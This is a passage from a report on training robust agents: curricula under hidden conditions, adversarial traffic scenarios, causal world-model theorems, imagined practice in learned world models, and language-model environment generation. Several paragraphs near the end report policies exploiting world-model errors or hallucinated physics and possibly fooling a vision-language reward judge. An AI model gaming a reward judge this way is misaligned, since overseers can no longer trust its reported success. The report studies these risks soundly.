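The curriculum changes P(θ), the frequency of each level. If the agent's history is consistent with only one level, only that level's term remains, and its frequency doesn't matter as long as the curriculum includes it. For example, an agent that can see which bridges are rotten learns to cross the sound ones, whatever the proportion of rotten bridges in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could promise good behaviour under every deployment distribution because they assumed that the agent sees the whole level.

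Partial evidence can be enough for an agent to decide correctly despite the curriculum's shifted odds. Suppose unsafe bridges creak 80% of the time and safe ones 20%, and the agent should cross only if a bridge is more than 75% likely to be safe. With the deployment odds, a quiet bridge is 97% likely to be safe and a creaking one 69%, so the agent should cross only quiet bridges. With the curriculum's odds, a quiet bridge is 80% likely to be safe and a creaking one 20%, which leads to the same decisions. The shift does harm only if it moves the agent's belief across 75%.

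### Practising on ice without expecting it

The simplest correction is to let the curriculum control everything except the hidden condition, and to draw that from its true distribution. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. They tested it in a game where the agent goes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and finally eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is right in each level, and nothing shows which. The apple is right 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3 when it is, while the banana gives 10 when it is right. Always choosing the banana therefore gives an average reward of 3.0, compared with 2.1 for always choosing the apple.

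Ordinary level replay kept switching which fruit was correct because that raised regret, and its agents performed worst. Domain randomisation used the correct odds for the fruit, but its agents struggled with the rooms and levelled off at a return of about 1.0. Replay with naive grounding selected the rooms but not the fruit, and its agents solved more complicated layouts than agents trained with either of the other methods.

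Naive grounding is less useful where the hidden condition demands skill. A driver needs practice on ice, and true odds provide little of it. Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum add ice but corrects what the agent learns from it:

1. Level replay picks a stored level, and the agent starts to play it.
2. At each step, a belief model combines the deployment odds with what the agent has observed in this episode, and works out how likely each hidden condition is.
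3. The program draws a hidden condition from that belief and puts it into a second simulator, which otherwise copies the current state of the first.
4. The agent picks an action from its real observations, and the second simulator works out the reward and the next state.
5. The policy learns from this fictitious result, while the episode carries on in the original level.

The curriculum can still make half of the bridges unsafe. But when the agent steps onto a bridge that shows no sign of its condition, the second simulator makes it safe nine times out of ten, so the agent learns that crossing is worth 0.6. If the planks then give way in the original level, that becomes part of the history. The belief model then treats the bridge as unsafe, and the agent practises getting off it.

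Jiang and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the resulting policy makes nearly optimal decisions, judged by the true odds, in the situations that arise in any level possible under the true distribution. Training on levels drawn from that distribution guarantees nearly optimal decisions only on average.

The method was tested on the car-racing task. Each section of track could have invisible black ice, which makes braking and accelerating impossible. On training tracks, about 6% of sections were icy on average, which was also the rate assumed for deployment. The table gives average returns on the Formula 1 circuits.

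| Icy sections in the test | Domain randomisation | Level replay | Replay with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment rate | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR performed no worse in ordinary conditions and better on very icy tracks, though no method did well above 40% ice. Uncorrected replay did worst throughout because it gave drivers less ice than randomisation did, not because it made them too cautious. It probably favoured ice-free tracks because they offer higher returns and therefore more regret. Selecting for regret can therefore make training conditions too easy as well as too harsh.

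The method needs a simulator that can return to any exact state, and the deployment odds or an estimate of them. In the racing experiment the researchers had set the odds themselves, so the belief model was exact. If the odds give a condition zero probability, it never appears in the second simulator, and the agent learns nothing from it.

### Growing new levels from known ones

Few designers know how likely each level is in deployment, but many could collect a sample of levels. *DRED*, from Garcin and colleagues, starts with a sample of 512 moss-and-lava mazes and trains a variational autoencoder on them. This is a pair of neural networks: an encoder that compresses each maze into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder that turns codes back into mazes. To make a new maze, the program picks a point between the codes of two mazes from the sample and decodes it. Garcin and colleagues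 chose this over decoding random codes because it gives better mazes.

The program scores and replays mazes by the size of the agent's prediction errors, as the original level replay did, and discards new mazes that the agent never solves. Because unsuitable mazes do the most damage at the start, the program first draws almost entirely from the 512 originals and gradually shifts to the whole store.

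*DRED* agents earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method on 2,048 new mazes from the same source as the originals. On 448 edge cases, which fit the moss-and-lava pattern but had almost no chance of appearing among the originals, they solved about twice as many as the next best method. On 216 mazes with nine times the area, they solved three times as many.

ACCEL and the other methods that generate levels freely had small generalisation gaps but low scores, because their agents did badly even on the 512 originals. This comparison is partly unfair, since those methods didn't receive the originals. But when Garcin and colleagues gave ACCEL the same starting mazes, it still drifted away from them quickly. When they kept ACCEL's random edits and added *DRED*'s gradual move from known to new mazes, the combination beat every method except full *DRED*. Much of the benefit therefore seems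 to come from how often the agent returns to the originals, and less from the generative model. The evidence is limited to one kind of maze, whose pattern the researchers had written into a program.

*Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) shows that a seemingly harmless simplification of a task can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In the paper's version of Sokoban, a hidden variable determines whether the reward for pushing the box onto its goal is 10 or −10. The box is yellow in the good case and blue in the bad one, and the bad case is three times as common. The agent should therefore push only yellow boxes. If a curriculum makes every box yellow without changing the hidden variable, the average reward for pushing a yellow box becomes 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5, and the agent learns never to push. Agents trained with several established curriculum generators,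 which fixed the colour in this way, failed to learn to push yellow boxes.

Under a test proposed by Li and colleagues, a curriculum can safely change a variable if, given what the agent observes and does, that variable carries no further information about later rewards. The curriculum may therefore change the box's starting position but not its colour. To apply the test, a designer needs to know what causes what, but not how often anything happens, so it could help where the probabilities SAMPLR needs are unavailable.

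*GACL* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), designed with real robots in mind, alternates between reference tasks from the target setting and synthetic ones. Its success rates were 6.8% higher than the best earlier method's for wheeled robots in tight spaces and 6.1% higher for four-legged robots. The problem remains open. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) studies whether techniques that stabilise learning also help an agent adapt as its mix of levels changes.

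### Dangerous but believable traffic

Traffic researchers have large records of real driving, but these contain very few accidents. Researchers therefore often take a recorded scene and alter one vehicle's path so that it endangers the car under test. To keep the path believable, they use a learned traffic prior, a model trained on recorded driving that gives probabilities for where a vehicle will go next. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) credits a method called STRIVE with introducing such a prior into the search for accidents. It also reports that optimising only for danger often makes vehicles behave unrealistically, while strict realism often makes the scenes less dangerous.

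Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, separate what is impossible from what is merely unusual. Their generator, SAGE, starts from a pretrained traffic prior and proposes many paths for the other vehicle. Any path that leaves the road or hits a bystander's car ranks below every path that does neither. Among the acceptable paths, a score rewards danger to the car under test and penalises unnatural movement, such as turning sharply at very low speed. The team trains one copy of the model to favour danger and another to favour realism, then averages their weights:

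weights = (1 − λ) × realistic copy + λ × dangerous copy

Changing λ from 0 to 1 makes the traffic steadily more aggressive without further training.

The team compared SAGE with other generators on scenes from Waymo, a self-driving company. When the car under test followed its recorded path, SAGE at its most aggressive caused collisions in 76% of scenes, with a penalty of 1.4 for unnatural behaviour. At its most realistic, it caused collisions in 16%, with a penalty of 0.3. CAT, an earlier method, caused collisions in 95%, with a penalty of 8.9.

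SAGE was trained to reduce that penalty, so the comparison favours it. A more neutral measure is how far the vehicles' speeds and accelerations depart from those in the recordings, and by that measure SAGE was somewhat further from real traffic than CAT. Nie and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that SAGE finds coherent but rare events. That may be right, but the figures would be the same if such events never happened in real traffic.

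They also trained drivers by reinforcement learning against each kind of traffic. The table shows how these drivers did afterwards in ordinary recorded traffic.

| Traffic in training | Collisions | Routes completed | Average speed, compared with recorded traffic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 23% | 72% | 100% |
| Simple rule-based attacker | 13% | 63% | 66% |
| CAT | 18% | 67% | 80% |
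| SAGE | 16% | 77% | 103% |

Drivers trained against the rule-based attacker had the fewest collisions, but they lost a third of their speed and finished the fewest routes. This is the excessive caution expected from the bridge example. Drivers trained with SAGE avoided this caution and still had fewer collisions than drivers trained only on recordings. Realism may not explain the whole difference, because SAGE also introduced its attacks gradually.

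A believable scene can still be useless for training. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, point out that another driver's path may be reasonable and still leave the car no way to escape. They trained a generator to prefer scenes that a rule-based expert survives when it knows in advance where every vehicle will go. The number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, and near misses remained just as close. In ordinary traffic, driving agents trained on recordings crashed in 18.7% of scenes, those trained on unrestricted attacks in 16.0%, and those trained on solvable attacks in 14.8%. The difference between the last two rates is within the variation between runs, which isn't surprising because only 4% of the original attacks were unsolvable. Choosing scenes by the agent's predicted chance of failure lowered the rate further, to 11.8%. The expert avoids collisions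 only by braking or accelerating, so the generator may also have learned to leave out scenes where an agent could have swerved to safety.

Results from late 2026 suggest that the benefits of training on well-chosen dangerous scenes carry over to other tests. *CriticalScenes* (2026) trained driving systems on generated scenes and tested them in a different environment. One system's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, but another's barely changed, from 66.7% to 65.2%. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), training on scenes that targeted each system's own weaknesses roughly halved collisions for both systems tested and largely preserved normal driving. Dangerous scenes that didn't target a particular system helped only one of them. All these tests were simulations, so they don't show what would happen on real roads.

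### Should imagination stay close to the data?

When an imagined situation stays close to real ones, they are evidence that it is plausible. If a generated maze resembles 512 real ones, there is some reason to expect others like it, and the results for *DRED* and SAGE suggest that staying close helps. It also limits the harm done if the imagined situations are wrong. *RiskStage* (2026) varied the share of dangerous scenes in training, and all three of its driving systems scored best at 25% or 50%, rather than 100%, in simulations where the car's actions affected what happened next.

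But a sample can omit things that matter. If one in a thousand deployment levels is of a certain kind, a random sample of 512 levels has a 60% chance of including none of that kind, and a model that interpolates between known levels is unlikely to invent it. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that models fitted to mostly ordinary driving have trouble generating dangerous scenarios. The world also changes, so even a perfect record of past conditions can become outdated. For these reasons, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* argues for a training process that keeps generating new challenges, in a space of tasks at least as complex as the real world.

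SAGE can deliberately generate situations outside its data. Nie and colleagues amplify the weight change that made the model more dangerous, which produces attacks beyond those of either copy, and they recommend using these attacks for stress tests. A stress test can reveal a weakness even if no one knows how likely the situation is. Deciding whether to train for that situation is harder, because training changes how the car drives everywhere else.

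Knowledge of traffic and vehicles, as well as frequency, can be evidence that a scene is plausible, even if no camera has recorded it. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes methods that build or check scenes using traffic rules, accident statistics and expert knowledge, and *RiskFlow* (2026) uses vehicle dynamics and road maps. Such knowledge usually shows that a scene could happen, but gives little indication of how often.

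A rough estimate of the odds is often enough. In the bridge example, the designer only has to know that more than 75% of bridges are safe. The odds hardly matter when the agent can recognise the new condition. An agent can train on any number of burning bridges and still cross the others, though this takes some extra training time, so designers can freely imagine dangers that are easy to see. Dangers that are both unprecedented and hidden are harder to prepare for. For example, a new road coating might look like ordinary tarmac but turn slippery in the cold. A car that prepares for it has to drive more slowly on all tarmac, and its designers have no records from which to judge how much speed is worth giving up.

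## Can an agent imagine new situations with a model of its world?

In the methods so far, people supplied the list of conditions, the simulator or the sample of levels. An agent with a world model, a learned model that predicts how the environment responds to actions, might need less of this input. It could use the model to predict what would happen if the floor were wet, and practise in that simulated situation. Several recent systems are described as agents that "imagine", but most of them imagine something other than new conditions.

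### Imagined actions and imagined circumstances

A driver who thinks "if I brake now, I will stop before the crossing" is planning. A driver who thinks "if this road were icy, I wouldn't stop in time" is considering a circumstance that doesn't hold. Zhu's notation separates the two. The probability of the next state s′ is

p(s′ | s, a, e)

where s is the current state, a is the action and e is the environment, which corresponds to a level. A planner leaves e as it is and compares different actions. An agent that anticipates new conditions has to vary e, and then plan for each version it finds plausible.

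*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) presents Agima, a planner in which a single model proposes a move, draws a picture of the board after that move, and uses the picture to propose the next one. After training on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes, Agima solved 40% of puzzles with four boxes while seeing the real board only once every five moves. A version that learned to propose moves without drawing pictures solved 2%. Success fell to 1% when the researchers replaced the pictures with blank grey images, so the content of the pictures matters. Agima also performs "counterfactual branching", but the branches differ only in the agent's moves and never in the conditions it faces, such as how heavy the boxes are.

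*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents. Before acting, the agent decides how many steps to look ahead, runs its world model for that many steps, and reconsiders its action in light of the result. Without extra training, the agent succeeded on 36% of simulated household tasks, compared with 28% for the best of the other prompting methods. This kind of foresight can make an agent more robust, as the four-box puzzles show, but the agent starts imagining only once it is already in the new situation.

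A third system copes with a new situation by imagining the familiar one, which is almost the opposite of what anticipation requires. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming the Unseen*, trained a robot arm to predict its next observation. If somebody moves an object during a task, the observation no longer matches the prediction. The robot then locates the object, moves its gripper by the distance the object moved, and carries on as if it were still in the familiar scene. On a real robot, this succeeded in 83.3% of attempts after large displacements, compared with 3.3% without the imagined observations.

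An agent can also combine planning with hypothesising. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that is uncertain about both its current state and which changes have affected its environment. It plans using a joint probability distribution over the two. The paper proves that the value of a plan still has the mathematical form that standard planners for partially observable problems rely on, so the extra uncertainty doesn't require a wholly new kind of planner. Such an agent does consider that circumstances may be different, but only in ways that its model can express.

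### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent needs a model of the world to be robust and can't rely on good habits alone.

A causal model is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. If a river sometimes floods and the floods sometimes damage a bridge, the diagram has an arrow from the river to the bridge.

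An intervention changes a variable from outside. If engineers repair the bridge, it becomes safe whether or not the river has flooded. A safe bridge is ordinarily some evidence that the river has been calm, but it is no evidence either way if engineers have just repaired it. An agent can make this distinction with a causal model, but not with only a record of how often floods and damage occur together.

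The theorems use "local" interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores all the others. Such a rule can fix the variable at one value, shift it by a set amount (as when every object moves 10 cm to the left) or swap its values. A mixture picks among several interventions at random. The agent learns which intervention or mixture has taken place, then chooses a policy for the changed environment. Richens and Everitt prove three things:

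- If the agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal diagram and all the probabilities, for every variable that affects the reward.
- If its regret is never more than δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.
- Conversely, a causal model is enough to find the best policy after any such intervention. If its probabilities are off by at most a small ε, the regret grows in proportion to ε.

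The first two results hold for "almost all" environments. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how much the reward fluctuates but not its average.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof finds the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. In the last section's bridge example, crossing earns 1 if the bridge is safe and −3 if it isn't, and staying earns 0. The agent sees neither the river nor the state of the planks. An observer who knows these rewards wants to infer, from the agent's choices alone, the probability p that a flood makes the bridge unsafe.

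The observer offers the agent a mixture. With probability q the river floods, and otherwise engineers repair the bridge. The bridge is then unsafe with probability qp, so crossing is worth

1 − 4qp

An agent with zero regret crosses when q is small and stays when q is large. It switches when the value of crossing is zero, which happens at p = 1/(4q). If the agent switches at q = 0.5, p must be 0.5.

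Next, the observer keeps the river calm with probability q and otherwise breaks the bridge. If r is the probability that the bridge is unsafe after a calm spell, the agent switches when q(1 − r) = 0.75. A switch at q = 0.833 gives r = 0.1. Flooding the river therefore raises the chance of an unsafe bridge from 10% to 50%, which establishes the arrow from river to bridge and its probabilities. Richens and Everitt's algorithm finds the switching point by trying many random values of q. For longer chains of causes, it starts next to the reward and works backwards one variable at a time.

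Allowing the agent a little regret makes the observer's estimate of p less precise. If the agent may lose up to 0.1, it can switch anywhere that crossing is worth between −0.1 and 0.1, so a switch at q = 0.5 shows only that p is between 0.45 and 0.55. If floods changed the bridge's condition by just a few percentage points, the observer might not detect the link.

The argument doesn't depend on how the agent works. The observer could extract the causal model even from a neural network that nobody designed to reason about causes. The agent's policies contain the same information as a causal model, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent represents that model separately or uses it to imagine anything.

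### What the theorems leave out

The agent in these theorems always knows which intervention has taken place. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes their first two results stronger, because an agent that copes without this information could ignore it and cope just as well. But it limits the third result, because a causal model provides a good policy for ice once the agent knows there is ice, and noticing the ice is a separate task.

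The agent also does not come up with the possibility of ice. In the bridge example, the observer supplies every flood and repair. The theorems therefore show that a robust agent knows enough to work out what a new condition would mean, but they do not show whether it would ever consider that condition without being asked.

Richens and Everitt exclude changes to the set of variables, which aren't interventions, so their theory doesn't cover a cable across the floor if the model of the warehouse has no variable for cables. Their theorems also assume the agent is robust to every local intervention on every relevant variable, which no real agent is. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have learned part of the causal model.

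The most awkward restriction for reinforcement learning is that the agent's decision must not influence the parts of the environment that determine its reward. A doctor who estimates a patient's risk from symptoms satisfies this condition, but a robot that moves boxes doesn't. Richens and Everitt say that the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs and expect to be able to drop it. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* cites a later paper that, going by its title, does so, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even under Mediation*.

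A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), takes a different approach to tasks where an agent's actions affect its environment. It considers agents that see the environment's full state and pursue many simple goals, such as steering it into a desired state. If an agent's regret is small enough across a varied enough set of goals, its policy contains an accurate model of how the environment responds to its actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to agents that see only part of the state, and to less capable agents, using goals made of just two subgoals.

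These results cover more realistic tasks, but they are about planning, since the goals vary while the environment stays the same. An agent that can do anything you ask in one kitchen must know what its actions do there, but it may not know what they would do on a wet floor. The 2024 theorems cover fewer tasks but are more relevant to this report because they deal with changing circumstances.

They also imply that if a robust agent must know the causal model, no agent can become robust from data that don't determine that model. Suppose that in all the warehouse records, wet floors and warning signs appear together. The records are equally consistent with wet floors causing signs and with signs causing wet floors, so an agent can't tell from them whether removing the sign would dry the floor. People know it wouldn't because they know other things about signs. An agent would need either experiments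 or suitable prior assumptions. A robot can experiment on whatever it can touch by acting on it, but it can't experiment on things outside its control, such as the weather.

### Learning a model that holds in every level

A world model must be accurate enough for an agent to practise in it. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) let an agent explore many levels of a simulator without a reward, and learn a single world model of them all. When someone later specifies a task, the agent trains for it entirely inside the model.

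They want low regret in every level, for every task that anyone might specify. With γ as the discount factor and rewards between 0 and 1, they show that

regret in a level ≤ 4γ / (1 − γ)² × model error in that level

The error is the average total variation distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state, or roughly the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. It is averaged over the steps of an exploration policy that seeks out the model's mistakes, so it covers whatever a later task may require. The derivation also assumes that the model summarises past observations without losing anything important, and that training finds the policy that performs best in the model.

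This bound is very loose, and actual regret may be far lower. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound multiplies the error by 39,600. The largest possible return is 100, so if a model misplaces 0.1% of the probability at each step, the bound allows a regret of about 40. At an error of just over 0.25%, the bound exceeds 100 and guarantees nothing. The multiplier is so large because a mistake can occur at any of the hundred or so steps that matter, and each one can spoil all the reward that follows. The bound still gives a reason to reduce the largest error across levels, rather than the average error that ordinary training reduces.

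WAKER collects more data from levels that the world model predicts badly. Nobody can measure the true error, so WAKER trains several networks to make the same prediction and uses their disagreement as an estimate. It picks one level in five at random and otherwise favours levels with high disagreement.

In one test, a simulated agent pushes coloured blocks to their goals. The levels differ in room size and in the number and colours of the blocks. Rigter and colleagues tested each policy on 100 random levels and averaged the ten worst results. On a sorting task, WAKER scored 0.711 and domain randomisation scored 0.397. WAKER's average score over all levels was at least as good as randomisation's. Its advantage in the worst levels was usually smaller for two-legged and one-legged robots on rough ground. For example, a simulated walker scored 818 with WAKER and 749 with randomisation in its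 worst levels.

They also added one more block than in any training level. Averaged over all levels and tasks, WAKER then scored 0.530 and randomisation 0.329. But a simple scheme that mostly sampled the levels a human expert considered most complex scored 0.515. On terrain steeper than any in training, that scheme did slightly better than WAKER for the walker. WAKER's advantage over it is that nobody has to know in advance which levels are hard.

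How the agent explores matters at least as much as which levels it explores. When it moved at random inside each level, its worst-case score on the sorting task was nearly zero with either method.

WAKER takes a step towards anticipation by using the agent's own model to find levels it predicts poorly, then training the agent on them. But the levels still come from a simulator that people wrote, and the agent has to visit them before it can imagine them well. Disagreement between networks can also miss errors, because networks that learned from the same data may make the same mistake.

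### Practice in a recorded world

In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained an agent without the simulator. For each of seven Procgen games, they recorded a million steps of play by expert, mediocre and random players in 200 levels. A world model learned to predict the next frame from the last four frames and actions, and other networks learned to predict rewards and when an episode ends. The agent then trained only on frames the model generated.

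An imagined episode starts from a recorded frame and runs for a limited number of steps. Güzel and colleagues treat each combination of starting frame and episode length as a level, and use prioritised level replay to choose among levels. They score each level with a measure similar to positive value loss, so episodes that turn out better than the agent predicted are favoured.

On levels of the real games that weren't in the recordings, the agent beat every method that learned directly from them. For example, it scored 6.20 in CoinRun, compared with 5.31 for the best alternative, and 5.78 in Jumper, compared with 3.92. But when the starting frames and lengths were random, training in the same world model did only about as well as the best method without one. Choosing the starting frames and lengths by replay improved scores by 16% to 41%, depending on the game.

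This is good evidence that an agent can learn in a generated world and use what it learned in levels that neither it nor the model has seen. It is weaker evidence that an agent can imagine new conditions, because every episode begins in a recorded situation and the test levels come from the same generator as the recorded ones. The curriculum can pick a difficult moment from the recordings and let the agent try something new there, but it cannot introduce a new condition such as lower gravity.

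Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, tested the approach on a real robot arm. Their world model, trained on videos of many robots, starts from a single photograph and generates a video of what the arm's actions would do. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, judges from the video whether the robot completed the task, and that judgment provides the reward. The table shows how often the real robot succeeded after three kinds of training, all of which started from the same kind of pretrained model.

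| Task | Copying demonstrations only | Then practice in a hand-built simulator | Then practice in a learned world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant into the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant into the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

Practice in the learned world model led to better results on three of the four tasks, even though only the hand-built simulator included copies of the test scenes. The two kinds of practice also used different tasks and rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator. But it does show that robots can apply what they learn in generated video to physical objects.

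A model that can start from any photograph is also much easier to vary than a simulator with a fixed list of settings. Sharma and colleagues used an image editor to put distracting objects into the scenes, and trained the robot on the edited pictures. They also wrote new instructions for objects already in view. Inside the world model, success on the original set of tasks rose from 74% to 78% with the distracting objects and to 81% with the new instructions. They didn't measure these gains on the real robot, and the differences are only slightly larger than the margins of error. Here too, people and their tools proposed the new situations, and the world model predicted what would happen in them.

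In another experiment, the robot practised in imagination from a photograph of the real test scene before moving. Its success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, though it generally got worse at other tasks. This could be very useful to a robot that has time to practise, but it prepares the robot for a situation it already faces, so it is closer to planning than to foresight.

Much larger generative simulators, such as Google DeepMind's Genie and NVIDIA's Cosmos, learn from huge collections of video, so they could in principle supply far more varied worlds to practise in. Güzel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown such models to be useful for training generalist agents. World-Gymnast supports the general idea, but its world model has only 600 million parameters and specialises in robot scenes.

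Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues that agents should do most of their learning in world models wherever real mistakes are expensive. Yang's world model predicts rewards and the effects of actions, and learns which tasks are realistic. It could then generate its own curriculum, for example by producing office tasks that resemble people's recorded computer use. That would bring an agent closer to supplying its own situations, but a generator that learns what is typical from records will mostly produce typical tasks.

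### Wrong where it matters most

A world model might be trained on recordings of careful drivers, who brake hard on dry roads and gently on snow. If an agent uses the model to predict what happens when it brakes hard on snow, the model has to combine what it has learned about each, because no recording shows the two together. It may well predict that the car stops as quickly as it would on a dry road, and it could make this error even if its predictions were excellent for every road in the recordings. An agent that practises in this model will learn that snow is harmless.

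Sharma and colleagues report that their world model can't handle a starting photograph that is far from its training data. Yang expects rare failures with serious consequences to also be hard to model, because there are few examples to learn from. Imagined practice would be most valuable for those situations, since nobody wants a robot to practise them in reality.

Small errors also accumulate. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time, a sequence of 20 steps is entirely right 82% of the time, and a sequence of 100 steps only 37%. In Pacman, Agima succeeded in 37% of games when it saw the real screen every five moves, and in 7% when it saw the screen every ten. When the researchers replaced the predicted pictures with true ones in the five-move version, success rose to 81%, so prediction errors caused more than half of the failures in that version. Liu and colleagues limit how far their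 agent looks ahead partly for this reason.

Training makes matters worse, because an agent looks for whatever scores well, including actions the model overrates by mistake. Suppose a familiar manoeuvre is worth 10, which the model predicts correctly. Ten untried manoeuvres are all worth 0, but the model's estimates for them have random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Although the errors are zero on average, the agent considers only the highest estimate, which will be about 15 on average. In 82% of such cases, at least one untried manoeuvre looks better than the familiar one, so the agent picks the one with the highest estimate and gets nothing.

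A learned judge can make similar mistakes. In World-Gymnast, the vision-language model may classify a failed attempt as a success, and the robot would then learn to produce videos that look successful. Sharma and colleagues also warn that policies may exploit hallucinated physics, and they want rigorous safety checks before anyone uses such policies where failure is dangerous. Choosing levels automatically could add to the problem, because a score that favours unexpectedly good outcomes will tend to favour episodes where the model mistakenly gives a reward, at least until the agent learns to expect it.

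A planner can reasonably defend against all this by avoiding actions that its model has little data on, as RAMBO trains an agent to do. An agent preparing for new conditions can't protect itself in the same way, because it can't choose those conditions. A driving agent, for example, can avoid braking hard but may still have to drive in snow. If an agent assumes the worst about every unfamiliar condition, it will become as cautious as the worst-case policies that stay put because the power might fail.

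More real data would help. WAKER gathers data where its networks disagree, and Yang wants developers to keep correcting world models against records of what really happened. Sharma and colleagues tried a version of this. They updated their world model with about 100 real attempts per task and retrained the robot in it, and success at closing the drawer rose to 95%. But these corrections require visiting a condition to collect data, so the condition is no longer new once the model has been corrected for it.

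A model can predict what will happen in conditions nobody has met only if its knowledge from other conditions carries over. For example, a model that has learned how friction affects braking can predict what a car will do on a new surface if given how slippery that surface is. Richens and Everitt's third theorem describes the ideal case, in which causal knowledge alone is enough. It is unclear how much of such knowledge a video model learns. Yang trained world models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters and found that larger ones fitted their training videos better. This shows progress on situations like those in the videos, but Yang is uncertain whether more data or better designs will make the models reliable in scenes unlike any they were trained on.

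## Do language models supply better hypotheses about deployment?

A language model has two advantages over level choosers and world models for hazards missing from the simulator or the recordings. Its training text includes bug reports, accident investigations and complaints, so it can name a loose cable as a hazard even if this warehouse has never had one. It can also write code, so it can add the cable to the simulator, with a rule for what happens when a wheel hits it, instead of picking values for existing settings.

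In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), an early system of this kind, a language model writes each task together with the code for its environment and reward. Because the code is in Python, the system could in principle produce any environment that a computer can run. The paper acknowledges that some environments may resemble ones in the model's training data, although an online search found no exact matches. The system also uses a model of what people find interesting, which helps it avoid endless variations on one maze but doesn't measure how likely an environment is in deployment. Text is probably a biased guide to that likelihood, because people write more about strange failures than about routine ones.

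### From a proposal to a working environment

An agent can't train on a sentence such as "a supplier wants payment for an invoice that nobody approved". Something has to turn it into records, tools and a way of scoring the result. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LegoEnv*, automated the whole sequence for office software:

1. **Propose.** A language model reads public automation templates and operating procedures. It turns each into a plan that combines goals, a business rule, a set of records and some applications. The system then varies the plans by swapping or adding parts.
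2. **Build.** The same model then writes the request and puts the rule somewhere an employee might find it, such as a policy document or an email. It adds decoy records that almost satisfy the rule. It also writes a reference solution and a verifier, a program that checks the final records.
3. **Check.** The verifier must reject the starting records and accept the ones that the reference solution produces. Each change it requires must also depend on some step of that solution.
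4. **Try.** A capable agent attempts the task eight times. Its successful runs become demonstrations for other agents, and the verifier can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning.
5. **Repair.** If all eight attempts fail, the model that built the environment looks for the cause and fixes the shared part responsible, so that later environments benefit too.

The applications come from open-source software and the records from public datasets. The system built 5,465 environments this way, using 223 applications.

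The repair step showed that a task can read as reasonable and still be broken. In one round, 4,662 environments passed the automatic check, but the agent solved only 71.6% of them at least once. The other 1,324 also read as reasonable. In 52% of these, the verifier required something that was in neither the request nor the rule. In another 23%, the environment was faulty, for example because it lacked a necessary record or tool. The remaining 25% were sound but too hard for the agent. About one in five of the environments that passed the check was therefore broken. Repairing the broken ones and trying again raised the share solved at least once to 88.3%, though some of the increase may reflect the extra attempts. The 997 repairs addressed 33 root causes.

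Jiang and colleagues tested the trained models on AutomationBench, which has 600 business workflows in simulated applications, none of which appear in the training environments. A model with 27 billion parameters improved from 16.0% to 32.0% after copying demonstrations, and a weaker one improved from 3.2% to 23.2%. The demonstrations came from a stronger model that scored 37.6%, so part of the gain comes from imitating a better agent. After reinforcement learning on the training environments, the stronger model scored 40.3%, a gain too small to be statistically reliable. Its reward on the training environments kept rising long after its AutomationBench score had levelled off.

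Both weaker models also became five to eight points worse at recognising when they shouldn't use a tool. Every training task required at least one change to the records, so training never rewarded an agent for declining.

### How realistic do the details need to be?

LegoEnv's real ingredients seem to help. With the same number of demonstrations, training on its environments raised the model's score from 16.0% to 29.5%, while four other public pipelines produced scores between 15.8% and 21.5%. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues replaced one ingredient at a time. The score was 30.3% with real ingredients, 28.0% when a language model invented the records, and 27.3% when it invented the goals. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the versions with invented ingredients also covered fewer distinct environments, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

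The invented goals show that a language model can produce an unrealistic mix of office tasks. Of the 3,471 goals it wrote, 332 involved deleting or archiving a row, compared with 11 of those taken from published procedures. Only 34 involved replying to a helpdesk ticket, compared with 302 of those from the procedures. The model had information about what each application could do, but not the procedures, and all the tasks it proposed were possible.

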